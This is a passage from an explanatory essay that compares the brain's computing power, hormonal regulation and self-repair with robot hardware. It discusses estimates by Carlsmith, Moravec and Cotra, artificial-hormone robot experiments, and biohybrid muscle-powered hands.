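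The second method applies Moravec's approach to other parts of the brain instead of the retina. An efficient image-recognition network that processes ten pictures a second needs about $10^{10}$ FLOP/s. To scale this up, Carlsmith must guess what share of the visual cortex does the same job, and how much larger the network would have to be to recognise things as well as a person. His guesses give totals from $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. He calls the guesses "very made-up" and compares estimating the share of the visual cortex to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

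The third method uses physics to look for a ceiling. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy as heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the absolute temperature. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could therefore pay for at most

$$\frac{20}{1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 310 \times 0.69} \approx 7 \times 10^{21} \text{ erasures per second}$$

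The maximum number of bits the brain can erase per second is also an upper limit on the FLOP/s required, if a computer needs no more than one FLOP per erased bit. No law of physics guarantees that condition. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought the requirement was far below this limit, mainly because neurons waste so much energy. One ordinary spike in the cortex dissipates at least ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a single bit.

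The fourth method compares how fast the brain and a computer chip move information. The V100, a chip sold for AI work in 2020, performs $10^{14}$ FLOP/s and moves data at least ten times as fast as one rough estimate for the brain. If the brain has a similar ratio of processing to data movement, it would need no more than $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. Carlsmith mentions this method only briefly and had not checked the figures for the brain.

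He concludes that it is more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and he sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s. These probabilities are his personal judgments, and he stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus.

Carlsmith tested his first method on the V100, a chip whose true speed he knew. It has 20 billion transistors that can each switch about a billion times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip and counted one FLOP per switch would estimate its speed at $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could overstate the brain's useful computation in the same way, but it could also understate it. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need at least $10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

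Even a good estimate of computing power would leave most of the problem unsolved. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power did not seem to be the main reason.

### The share that moves the body

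A robot that does manual work might need only the sensorimotor part of the brain's computation. By neuron count, that part is most of the brain. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The cerebral cortex has about 16 billion. Its motor areas cover less than a tenth of its surface, so they probably have about a billion. Based on tissue counts, the spinal cord has about 200 million neurons, including those that control the muscles of the limbs and trunk.

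Other measures rank these parts quite differently. Carlsmith reports that the cerebellum has 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass, and uses less than 10% of its energy. Most of its neurons are tiny granule cells, which typically have about four inputs each. The cerebellum's large output cells, the Purkinje cells, have far more. By textbook figures there are about 15 million of them with perhaps 200,000 inputs each, which comes to

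$$1.5 \times 10^7 \times 2 \times 10^5 = 3 \times 10^{12} \text{ synapses}$$

or at most 3% of the brain's total. If the whole brain needs $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the cerebellum needs $8 \times 10^{14}$ by neuron count but about $3 \times 10^{13}$ by this synapse count, assuming its synapses are about as busy as the rest. Computation happens mostly where signals arrive and combine, so the synapse count is probably the better guide.

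Reports suggest that some of the few people born without a cerebellum have nearly normal intelligence, although their movement can be impaired. Carlsmith doubts that this justifies leaving the cerebellum out of the estimate, because tasks such as neurosurgery or calligraphy may depend on it. The same caution applies to estimates for manual work.

Leaving out the rest of the brain is also hard, because manual work uses so much of it. Someone looking for a dropped screw uses the visual cortex, which Carlsmith very roughly puts at 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons, and needs memory and planning to decide where to look. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) describes motor control as a set of layers, from responses within milliseconds in the spinal cord to long-term planning in the cortex. No one has measured what share of the brain's computation these layers use together.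 If that share were between a tenth and a half, the requirement would drop from $10^{15}$ FLOP/s to between $10^{14}$ and $5 \times 10^{14}$, a small correction to an estimate whose range spans a factor of 10,000.

### How much one cell computes

All these estimates would be far too low if each neuron were a powerful computer. The strongest evidence for this comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In 2020 they trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a single neuron from the cortex, including its dendrites, the branches that receive signals. They fed the model random inputs, and the networks learned to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. A network needed seven layers to do this well.

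Carlsmith calculates that this network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the cell's activity, or $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s. For $10^{11}$ neurons, the total is $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, which is two million times his central figure and not far below the limit from physics.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make a cell's response to one input depend strongly on others arriving nearby. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. They noted that a more thorough search might find a smaller network for the complete cell. In 2003, a much smaller, two-layer network had already accounted for 94% of the variance in the output of another detailed model neuron, though this is easier than predicting the exact timing of spikes.

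Imitating a cell is also a different task from doing its job. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict but which can't do everything a supercomputer can. Similarly, a neuron may be hard to predict because of electrical details that don't affect how well a hand grips a key. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real neuron a task that normally takes a large network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single cells do a great deal of useful computing, but Paul Christiano, one of Carlsmith's advisers, was very sceptical that a cell could do it.

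The shape of a neuron suggests a more modest allowance for dendrites. A simple model neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies one further step of 10 FLOP needs 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 inputs this way, and the cell then combines their results in the same way, the total is 1,120 FLOP, only 11% more. Because the branches form a tree, there can't be more of these extra steps than there are inputs, so the total can rise by a factor of about 11 at most. This limit assumes that the branches compute only when inputs arrive and don't influence one another much.

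Much of the detail in a biological motor circuit might be dispensable. In a crab's stomach, about 30 neurons produce a rhythm that drives the muscles. Models with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythm, and if only the rhythm matters, a simple timer might replace the whole circuit. But Eve Marder, who studies these cells, told Carlsmith that their complexity helps the animal move smoothly from one pattern of activity to another, which most models can't do. A robot hand also has to change smoothly from carrying a key to turning it, so some of the apparently unnecessary detail may matter for dexterity, though the robot probably wouldn't have to reproduce every neural spike.

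### What robots carry and what they borrow

Robot computers have reached the lower and middle parts of Carlsmith's range. In August 2025, Nvidia released Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoids and other robots. It draws up to 130 watts, and Nvidia advertises about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second. This figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip half of the arithmetic because the numbers are zero. With 8-bit numbers and nothing skipped, the chip performs about $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second.

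The 8-bit figure is the fairer comparison with the brain. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits are precise enough to represent the effect of a spike, since one study found at least 4.7 bits of information in each synapse. At that precision, a robot with this computer has about half the computing power that he thinks is probably enough for an entire human brain.

Jetson Thor has much less memory than the brain. If the brain's $10^{14}$ synapses each hold 5 bits, they store about 60 terabytes, roughly 500 times Jetson Thor's 128 gigabytes. The networks that run on robots are smaller still. The 2025 version of Figure's Helix system used two networks. One had 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and interpreted the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. The other had 80 million and produced movements 200 times a second. Helix 02 added a third, with 10 million parameters,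 to control balance and movement 1,000 times a second. This stack of fast and slow controllers resembles the one that Fellous and colleagues describe. If a parameter corresponds roughly to a synapse, though, even the largest of these networks has at least 10,000 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.

A network this size doesn't use anything like the brain's estimated computation either. Running it takes about two FLOP per parameter for each small piece of image or text. If a glance at a kitchen counter involves 500 pieces, eight glances a second take

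$$2 \times 7 \times 10^9 \times 500 \times 8 \approx 6 \times 10^{13} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

A robot can also use computers located elsewhere. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, in 2025, ran its large network in a data centre and a small one on the robot. The robot acted about a quarter of a second after its cameras took a picture, which is close to a person's reaction time for pressing a button. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates the brain's computing power at $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, similar to that of a single H100, a standard data-centre chip of the time. A company could connect one robot to several such chips if the work were valuable enough. The quick corrections that stop a glass from slipping would have to be computed on the robot, because a delay or a lost connection could make it drop the glass, but they need little computation.

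This makes it hard to blame the clumsiness of today's robots on slow processors. Erdil argues that AI systems already use at least as much computation and data as the brain, so the brain's advantage must lie in its algorithms. The claim about data is doubtful for robots. Language models are trained on far more text than any person reads, but no robot has had a similar advantage over people in experience handling objects.

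### How an estimate becomes a year

To turn his estimate into a date, Moravec added a price. He reasoned that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, which he took to mean a "brain" for about $1,000. Robot programs in 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS, so they had to become 200,000 times faster, or double in speed about 17.6 times. The date depends on how long each doubling takes:

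| Time to double | Year in which 100 million MIPS arrives |
|---|---|
| 12 months, the pace of the late 1990s | 2016 |
| 18 months, the pace of the 1980s | 2024 |
| 24 months, the pace of earlier decades | 2033 |

Moravec predicted that cheap computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s and that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

He was right about speed but wrong about memory. A graphics card that Nvidia released in 2022 for $1,600, or about $900 in 1998 money, performs roughly $8 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second on 32-bit numbers. He expected computers to keep their longstanding ratio of about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which would have meant 100 terabytes, but the card has 24 gigabytes.

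He was less definite about the robots themselves. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with hand-eye coordination among the highest peaks, and expected the flood to cover those peaks within another half century. That would be around 2048, so the absence of human-level robots in 2026 doesn't refute his forecast.

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) proposed that robots would repeat the evolution of animal brains about ten million times faster. He predicted that "universal robots" the size of people might appear by 2010, with the computing power of a lizard's brain (5,000 MIPS), and that owners could program them for almost any simple chore. Later generations would learn from reward with a mouse's 100,000 MIPS, and then from mental rehearsal with a monkey's 5 million. Desktop computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before 2010, and robots now carry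 computers with far more than 5 million, but no universal robot has appeared. Moravec did correctly predict a small robot vacuum cleaner that would fit under furniture, learn its way around a home and return to a dock to recharge.

The failed assumption was that capable software would soon follow fast hardware. Hanson had questioned this in 1998, noting that Moravec's examples of progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that researchers had always considered short of computing power. Many researchers believed their own fields were short of knowledge instead, which faster computers would not necessarily fix. Hanson also asked whether, by Moravec's logic, firing most researchers and spending the money on supercomputers for the rest would speed up progress. Using a simple model, Moravec answered that firing half of them would bring human-level AI forward by only one year,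 and that a team of ten would probably be too small to make all the necessary discoveries. He accepted that robots would need terabytes of knowledge, but still called computing power "the pacing factor for AI".

Physical Intelligence's results with the 15 chores favour Hanson's view. Its robot foundation model did far better than an ordinary vision-language model because of what it had already learned, not because it ran on a faster computer. Computing power still mattered, because nobody could have trained or run either model on the computers of 1998.

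In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Open Philanthropy circulated in 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to include the computation needed to create the software. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used Carlsmith's work to estimate how much computation such a system would need each second, and then used six anchors to estimate how much it would take to train one. The smallest anchor was the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, about $10^{24}$ FLOP, and the largest was all the computation in the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, about $10^{41}$ FLOP. A third used the amount of information in the human genome as a guide to the size of the trained network. The other three were based on how neural networks learn, and differed mainly in how long a system must act before anyone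 can tell whether it has done well.

A simplified example shows how to get from there to a year. Suppose a system uses $10^{16}$ FLOP for each second of experience and must learn from $10^{14}$ one-second examples. Training it takes $10^{30}$ FLOP. If a dollar bought $10^{17}$ FLOP in 2020, training would have cost $10 trillion that year. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two or three years. Cotra also assumed that the largest budget for training one system would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit set by the size of the economy. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every three years, the budget covers the cost of training in about 2033. If each example lasts 1,000 seconds, training takes 1,000 times as much computation, but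 the date moves only to about 2041.

Large errors in estimating the brain's computing power therefore cause fairly small errors in the date, as long as the trends continue. The date depends at least as much on the trends as on the biology. Cotra weighted each anchor and estimated an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she revised the date to about 2040.

Like Moravec's 1998 forecast, hers is for a date that has not yet arrived, and robots would be a poor test of it anyway. One of her main examples of transformative AI was a program, without a body, that could do the work of a professional over the internet. Her method also treats the cost of training as mainly the cost of computation. That suits a system that learns from text, which is easy to copy. A robot that learns by handling real objects also needs time, hardware and often a human operator, and faster chips don't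 speed up the physical events it learns from.

### Whether biology can date a machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about one from a figure for the other. A brain also runs on 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The amount of computation a machine needs depends on which algorithms people have discovered, and we can't predict when they will discover better ones from an estimate of the brain's computation. He thought AGI would probably come from methods unlike those of 2020, which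 would make forecasts based on the cost of training with current methods irrelevant.

Moravec's universal robots are a good example of what worried him. The hardware arrived without the ideas and experience that were also needed, and no one could have estimated from the retina calculation how long those would take.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that the biological estimates are more useful for setting bounds than for picking a year. If training by known methods would become affordable by some date even without a breakthrough, better methods could only make that date earlier. The reply is persuasive where more computation and data reliably produce more skill, as they have with language. It also answers the objection about watts, because more training often makes a neural network more capable, whereas more electricity alone doesn't make a computer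 more capable. But the argument holds only if everything else needed is available. For robots, a bound based on computation can be wrong because nobody has collected enough experience to train them or built a durable enough hand.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) disputes the common argument that human-level AI must be far away because the brain is so complex, poorly understood and efficient. Someone in 1900 could have said the same about birds, which have individually adjustable feathers, hollow bones, and muscles and nerves that correct their flight many times a second. Three years later, the Wright brothers flew with a petrol engine and wings that didn't flap. They understood very little about how birds work, but they had an engine with enough power for its weight and a way to steer. Evolution tends to produce complicated solutions whether or not the problem requires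 them, so a complicated body is weak evidence that its function is hard to match.

The argument fits the fact that robots have already managed without many human features. Physical Intelligence's robot could use a key without force sensors, five-fingered hands or spiking neurons. The argument is also a good answer to anyone who takes the Beniaguev result to mean that a robot needs $10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

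The best reply is that the Wright brothers matched only part of what a bird can do. An aircraft flies faster than any bird and carries more, but it can't land on a branch in a gust of wind, and it needs a runway, fuel and a mechanic. People valued speed and load enough to build airports. Suction cups in a parcel warehouse likewise do only part of what a hand can do, in a place set up for them. A human-level robot can't count on such preparations, so its job is more like landing on the branch. Some biological complexity that doesn't matter for one task may matter for a robot that has to do thousands.

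Kokotajlo's comparison also depends on identifying the right counterpart to engine power. He suggested the size of a neural network and the amount of training it gets. Moravec had based his forecast on processor speed, and robots passed his threshold without reaching human-level skill. Their neural networks still have far fewer adjustable connections than the brain, and they have had much less practice handling objects than people have. Either shortfall could explain why they have not reached that level.

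## Hormones, internal regulation and self-repair

A connection in the brain can have a strong effect when a person is alert and a weak one when they are drowsy, because the effect depends on the chemicals around it. These chemicals include hormones, which travel in the blood and reach almost every tissue, and neuromodulators such as dopamine and noradrenaline, which small groups of neurons release over wide areas of the brain. A cell responds only if it has a matching receptor, and two kinds of cell can respond to the same chemical in opposite ways. In a robot's network, by contrast, the connections usually stay fixed once training ends.

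Most of the brain's noradrenaline comes from a cluster of tens of thousands of neurons in the brainstem, whose fibres reach nearly every part of the brain. More noradrenaline generally makes a person more alert and readier to switch tasks.

Dopamine affects both learning and effort. Many dopamine neurons fire more when an action turns out better than expected and less when it turns out worse. A simple model of how this changes a connection is

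$$\Delta w = \eta\,\delta\,x$$

where $\Delta w$ is the change in the connection's strength, $x$ is how active the connection was, $\delta$ is the reward received minus the reward expected, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Parkinson's disease shows the effect on effort. It kills neurons that supply dopamine to the basal ganglia, and movements become slow and small although the muscles can still pull hard. Some people with the disease can even move fast for a moment in an emergency.

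### Adrenaline in a kitchen fire

Suppose a pan of oil catches fire. The cook jerks a hand away within a fraction of a second, before any hormone can take effect. Meanwhile the brain sends signals down the spinal cord to the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, and these glands release adrenaline into the blood. Over the next several seconds the heart beats faster and harder, the airways widen, the liver releases sugar, and more blood flows to the working muscles.

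The cook can now run faster and carry a child out of the house more easily. But adrenaline also makes the hands tremble, which makes it harder to fit a key into the back door. The body clears half of the adrenaline in a few minutes, and the effects fade.

A robot needs little of the body's hormonal response to an emergency, because its motors can draw full current within milliseconds and don't use sugar or oxygen. But it does need to change its priorities. For example, a robot that is washing up should stop, move faster, and accept the risk of knocking over a chair.

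### Robots with artificial hormones

Roboticists have tried to produce such changes with simulated hormones. Neal and Timmis (2003), in *Timidity*, introduced an artificial endocrine system, named after the body's hormone-producing glands. Neal and Timmis, in *Once More Unto the Breach… Towards Artificial Homeostasis?*, set out the mathematics. Each hormone is a single number, $c$, which rises when its gland detects something and otherwise decays:

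$$c(t+1) = \beta\,c(t) + \alpha \sum_i x_i$$

The $x_i$ are the gland's inputs, such as sensor readings, $\alpha$ sets how much hormone it releases, and $\beta$, which is less than 1, sets how slowly the hormone decays. An artificial neuron normally adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. With one hormone present, the sum becomes

$$u = \sum_i w_i x_i\,c\,s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the sensitivity of that input to the hormone. A single number can therefore turn a whole network up or down.

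In one experiment by Neal and Timmis, a wheeled robot had two small neural networks, one trained to drive onto a white placard and the other onto a black one. Each network had a matching gland, which released more hormone when the camera detected that network's colour, and the hormone strengthened the network. The robot alternated between the placards, pausing for a few minutes on each. Neal and Timmis conceded that standard programming could produce this behaviour without much difficulty. They also proposed a "tiredness" hormone that would rise as the battery ran down and steer the robot towards its charger, but their robot's controller did not yet use its battery sensor. In *A Biologically Inspired Approach to Long Term Autonomy and Survival*, Sauzé and Neal suggested artificial hormones for sailing robots that have to look after themselves at sea.

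Lola Cañamero has long built robots with internal needs, and her group ran a more thorough test. In *A Hormone-Driven Epigenetic Mechanism for Adaptation in Autonomous Robots*, Lones, Lewis and Cañamero (2017) gave a wheeled robot simulated energy, health and temperature. It lost one of its 100 units of energy every second and regained energy by driving up to pink balls. Collisions reduced its health, which blue balls restored, and moving fast made it hotter. If any of the three passed a fatal limit, the robot "died" and the run ended. Keeping internal conditions within safe limits is called homeostasis.

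They compared three versions. The basic robot responded directly to its needs. The second had a hormone for each need, released in proportion to the shortfall, and a fourth hormone that made it faster and less cautious about collisions when its needs were pressing. Its drive to find energy, for instance, was

$$D_E = \frac{s_E\,h_E}{s_T\,h_T}$$

where $h_E$ and $h_T$ are the levels of the energy and temperature hormones, and $s_E$ and $s_T$ are the robot's sensitivities to them. A hot robot was therefore less inclined to move. In the third version, the sensitivities also changed with experience:

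$$s(t+1) = s(t)\,\frac{h}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a constant that sets the speed of change. The robot became more sensitive to a hormone whose level stayed high and less sensitive to one whose level stayed low. The paper calls this epigenetic, after the biological processes that change gene activity.

| Measure | Basic | Hormones | Hormones with changing sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed when pushing obstacles aside (mm per second) | 60 | 150 | 230 |
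| Successful chases of moving balls | 13% | 72% | 87% |
| Average length of a chase (seconds) | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| Share of time spent chasing | 67% | 28% | 7% |
| Reached an energy source that appeared only briefly | 17% | 62% | 84% |

The third robot was good at chasing because its early chases made it overheat. Overheating raised its sensitivity to heat, so it began to ambush balls, staying still until one came close and then pursuing it at full speed, although nobody had programmed it to do this. In the simplest arena, however, all three robots kept themselves running about equally well.

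The results show that adjusting priorities can help a great deal in a harsh environment. They are weaker evidence on whether the adjustment has to resemble a hormone, because Lones and colleagues compared their robot only with simpler versions of itself, not with one that learned its priorities by an ordinary algorithm. The basic robot did poorly partly because it could not speed up when its needs became urgent, which a programmer could fix with one line of code. None of the robots had hands, so the experiments did not test manual skill.

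### Feeling, intelligence and skill

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio expect internal regulation to give machines an equivalent of feeling and also to help them work better across a range of environments. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they propose machines that try to preserve themselves, drawing on recent work with soft materials. They object that researchers usually define intelligence as achieving goals without asking "whose goals?" A dishwashing robot pursues its owner's goals and loses nothing if a plate breaks. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, a robot that tried to preserve itself would sense threats to its existence and have to develop feelings to guide its behaviour.

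Only the second expectation matters for manual work, and their paper proposes it without testing it. Cañamero's robots offer only weak support for it. All three versions had something to lose, including the basic one, which died in every run when movable obstacles surrounded it. Comparing them therefore shows the value of adjusting priorities, but doesn't show whether having something at stake helps.

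Fellous and colleagues argue that neuromodulation will be crucial for coordinated behaviour in artificial agents, because it can adjust many circuits together in response to a change or in anticipation of one. They also suggest that sensing pain and pleasure could form the basis of artificial emotions. Their broadest hypothesis is that embodiment is necessary, though perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. They point out that the only agents agreed to be intelligent have bodies.

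Those examples are also all made of cells and all evolved, so they don't show which of their features intelligence requires. The hypothesis would also create little extra work for a robot builder. Fellous and colleagues count a system as embodied if it has a body, real or simulated, that acts on its surroundings and senses the results. An ordinary robot arm with a camera meets most of that definition without any hormones.

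*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 requirements for general intelligence and examines six in depth, including embodiment. Bakshi argues that robot foundation models learn in the wrong order because they get concepts such as "cup" and "gently" mostly from web text and images before adding movement, whereas a child handles cups before talking about them. Bakshi also cites Damasio's work on patients who reason normally but make poor decisions, apparently because bodily signals no longer influence their choices.

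Yet Bakshi accepts that it "goes beyond the available evidence" to claim that a system without a body can't achieve general intelligence. The paper defends a more moderate claim, that a body provides some mental structures that training on language alone can't. Robot foundation models don't train on language alone, so this claim leaves open how much bodily experience they need. Emotion and self-generated goals, the two requirements on Bakshi's list that are closest to hormones, are among the 17 that the paper leaves for fuller investigation.

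A robot could be good with its hands without having feelings or general intelligence. Damasio's patients have trouble making good decisions, which is different from having trouble with manual tasks such as turning a key. Physical Intelligence's robot learned to wash a greasy pan by imitating recordings, and it didn't need to care about the result. Parkinson's disease is much better evidence about manual skill, but like the experiments with numb fingers, it mainly shows what people rely on, which may differ from what a robot needs.

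### What a battery gauge can replace

In *Emotions*, Arbib and Fellous distinguish showing an emotion to others from using it to organise behaviour. A household robot might do the first to seem friendly, but only the second affects how well it works. The roboticist Arkin thinks motivations and emotions act by changing the settings that control behaviour in both animals and robots. If he is right, engineers can identify which setting needs to change and find the simplest way to change it.

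| What the body regulates | Ordinary replacement | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | Battery gauge and a charging rule | Robot vacuum cleaners return to their docks every day |
| Overheating | Temperature sensor that limits motor current | Common in motor controllers |
| Caution near danger | Lower speed and force when a person is close | In use on industrial robots that work near people |
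| Learning from success and failure | A reward signal and a learning rate set in software | Works during training; seldom continues once a robot is in use |
| Competing needs over months of varied work | Task scheduler | Mostly assumed |

Even the slow fading of a hormone is easy to replace. A robot that leaves the sink to charge at 20% battery and returns at 21% will keep going back and forth. Programmers avoid this with two thresholds, such as leaving at 20% and returning at 90%. A hormone that decays slowly has a similar effect, and Neal and Timmis expected their artificial hormone, which replaces the function of a real one without the chemistry, to prevent rapid switching. In their equation, if $\beta$ is 0.99 and the program updates once a second, half of the hormone remains after 69 seconds.

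The case for simple replacements is weakest in the last row. A scheduler works well if its programmer foresaw the conflict. Suppose the battery is low, a finger motor is hot, a pot is about to boil over and a toddler has just walked in. A programmer can write a rule for that, but a home produces many such combinations, and no one has shown a robot coping with them unattended for months. Such a robot may need priorities that adapt to the household, as those of Cañamero's best robot adapted to its arena, though ordinary machine learning might supply them too.

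### Wear and repair

Living tissue repairs itself while it is in use. When someone cuts a finger, the blood clots within minutes, immune cells clear away bacteria and dead tissue, and skin cells divide until they close the gap. Even without injury, the outer layer of the skin replaces itself about once a month. Muscle fibres that regularly pull hard grow thicker. Bone grows where the load is greatest, which is why tennis professionals have thicker bones in the racket arm. But cartilage hardly heals, and people lose touch fibres as they age.

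A robot hand doesn't get stronger with use. At one grasp every ten seconds, the hand in the durability test described earlier would need new fingertips after 6 to 11 hours and new sensor wires after 12 to 19. The share of time that such a hand is available for work is

$$A = \frac{T}{T + M}$$

where $T$ is the working time between failures and $M$ is the time a repair takes. If rewiring takes two hours, the wires alone keep the hand out of action 9 to 14% of the time. If the fingers snap off and a new set takes five minutes to fit, the figure is under 1%.

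Quick replacement therefore provides much of the benefit of healing, but the owner has to pay for the parts. A hand that works 20 hours a day at this rate makes 2.6 million grasps a year and would use roughly 400 to 600 sets of finger wiring, which is more than any household would pay for. If the wires lasted a hundred times longer, the owner would need four to six sets a year, which seems closer to servicing a car. These figures come from one research hand, and commercial hands may last much longer, but there is little independent evidence either way.

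Self-healing materials are another option. Some soft polymers have chemical bonds that form again when the two sides of a cut touch, though some need heat. Man and Damasio cite work on electronic skin that detects where it is damaged, and on another kind that heals itself in water. Self-healing materials help with cuts and punctures but not much with wear, because the rubber rubbed off a fingertip is no longer there to rejoin. Skin replaces what wears away by growing new cells underneath. For a robot, a cheap, replaceable rubber cap is probably better than a self-healing one.

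### Hands with living muscle

A few laboratories have tried the most literal form of copying by building "biohybrid" robots, which contain living muscle. The University of Tokyo's *Biohybrid hand gestures with human muscles* (2025) describes the largest step towards a hand, an 18-centimetre device with five jointed fingers and a 3D-printed plastic skeleton. The engineers grew thin strips of human muscle, rolled them into bundles, and connected the bundles to the fingers with cables. Electric currents made the hand form the scissors gesture and grasp the tip of a pipette.

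Each bundle pulls with about 8 millinewtons and shortens by about 4 millimetres, according to *Biohybrid hand actuated by multiple human muscle tissues* (2025). That force is less than a tenth of the weight of a house key. The muscle tired after ten minutes of stimulation and recovered within an hour of rest. The hand has to hang in liquid, where its fingers float back into place because they can't straighten themselves. Whalen reports in *Biohybrid Hand* that the muscle lasted 175 days in the laboratory. Because the muscle tires so quickly, that figure shows how long the tissue stayed alive, not how long it could work.

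Lab-grown muscle is weak mainly because it is immature and has no blood supply. Pajouhande, Celikkin and colleagues (2026), in *Bioprinting-Enabled Customization of Biohybrid Actuators*, explain that oxygen and nutrients usually soak only 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres into such tissue. If they reach a depth $d$ in a cylinder of radius $R$, the share of its cross-section that they supply is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{R}\right)^2$$

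With $d$ at 0.15 millimetres, a strand 0.3 millimetres thick is fully supplied, while one 3 millimetres thick is supplied across only 19% of its cross-section, and the rest is likely to die. This is why the Tokyo engineers used bundles of thin strips. Even the living part pulls weakly. The two devices in the review with a measured force per area produced about 0.7 and 4.5 kilopascals, while natural muscle reaches about 250.

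Other groups have improved how the muscle connects to the machine. *Biohybrid Tendons Enhance the Power‐to‐Weight Ratio and Modularity of Muscle‐Powered Robots* (Castro, Heisser and colleagues, 2025) describes attaching strips of mouse muscle to artificial tendons made of a tough gel. Earlier designs wrapped the muscle directly around the skeleton, so much of the tissue served only to hold the muscle in place. The tendons raised the power-to-weight ratio about elevenfold.

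| Device | Force of the muscle (millinewtons) | Reported durability |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo hand, one bundle | about 8 | Tired after 10 minutes; alive for 175 days |
| Mouse muscle with gel tendons | about 0.4 | More than 7,000 contractions |
| Printed muscle and tendon | 0.30–0.35 | Still working after 3 months in culture |
| Walking robot controlled by light | 0.7–1.4 | 2–3 weeks |

The last two rows are from a review by Pajouhande and colleagues, who note that its lifetimes are for tissue kept in culture and stimulated only occasionally. At one contraction every ten seconds, 7,000 contractions would take about 19 hours, which is no better than the wires in the robot hand above, although the muscle may not have reached its limit. Self-repair is the main attraction of living parts, but only one of the 13 devices in the review had demonstrated it, by recovering after a toxin injured the muscle.

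Muscle-powered robots reported in late 2026 showed further progress, but they were small and none is close to doing a household chore. In October, engineers got up to eleven times more movement from a similar amount of tissue by designing the muscle and its soft frame together on a computer, according to ETH Zurich's *One small leap for a muscle, one giant step for robotics* (2026). Their robots could jump, swim, walk and grasp. Thompson (2026), in *Walking biohybrid robots combine embedded electronics with organic muscles*, describes a walking robot almost the size of a sugar cube, with conducting threads in its muscle that both trigger contractions and carry sensory feedback.

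### Why a complicated cell may not be needed

It might seem that a robot will never match a body whose smallest parts are beyond any computer's ability to simulate. A typical human cell has roughly $10^{14}$ atoms, and a simulation that follows each of them has to advance in steps of about $10^{-15}$ seconds. At 100 operations per atom per step, one second in the life of one cell takes

$$10^{14} \times 10^{15} \times 100 = 10^{31} \text{ operations}$$

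A supercomputer that performs $10^{18}$ operations a second would need about 300,000 years.

As with neurons, though, imitating a cell is a different task from doing its job. An engineer can tell whether a bicycle tyre will hold up a rider from its pressure and the area touching the road, without simulating the air molecules inside. Similarly, bending a finger takes a certain force, speed and range of movement, and a motor can supply these without reproducing what happens inside a muscle cell.

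Much of a cell's machinery also does jobs that a robot doesn't need done. A cell has to feed itself, make its own parts and divide, while a robot gets its parts from a factory. Many of the body's hormones exist to keep cells fed, watered and at the right temperature, so a robot without cells can leave out most of that regulation. The Tokyo hand needs liquid around it because it has living muscle.

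This doesn't guarantee a cheap replacement for everything cells do. No artificial fingertip can regrow for decades while staying sensitive enough to feel a page. The owner of a robot in a city flat would have to pay for spare fingers and for someone to fit them. Worn fingertips could stop a robot from working altogether if it were on a boat months from port.

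## How much experience a robot needs to learn from

A robot with manufactured fingertips still has to acquire the skill of using them. People get that skill partly from evolution and partly from years of practice. Moravec thought evolution's share explained why robots were so far behind. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who disagrees with him, quotes the passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

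Moravec argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience of how to survive, while abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". By those figures, evolution has had 10,000 times as long to work on seeing and moving. Picking up a cup feels easier than arithmetic because people are extremely good at it and still bad at arithmetic.

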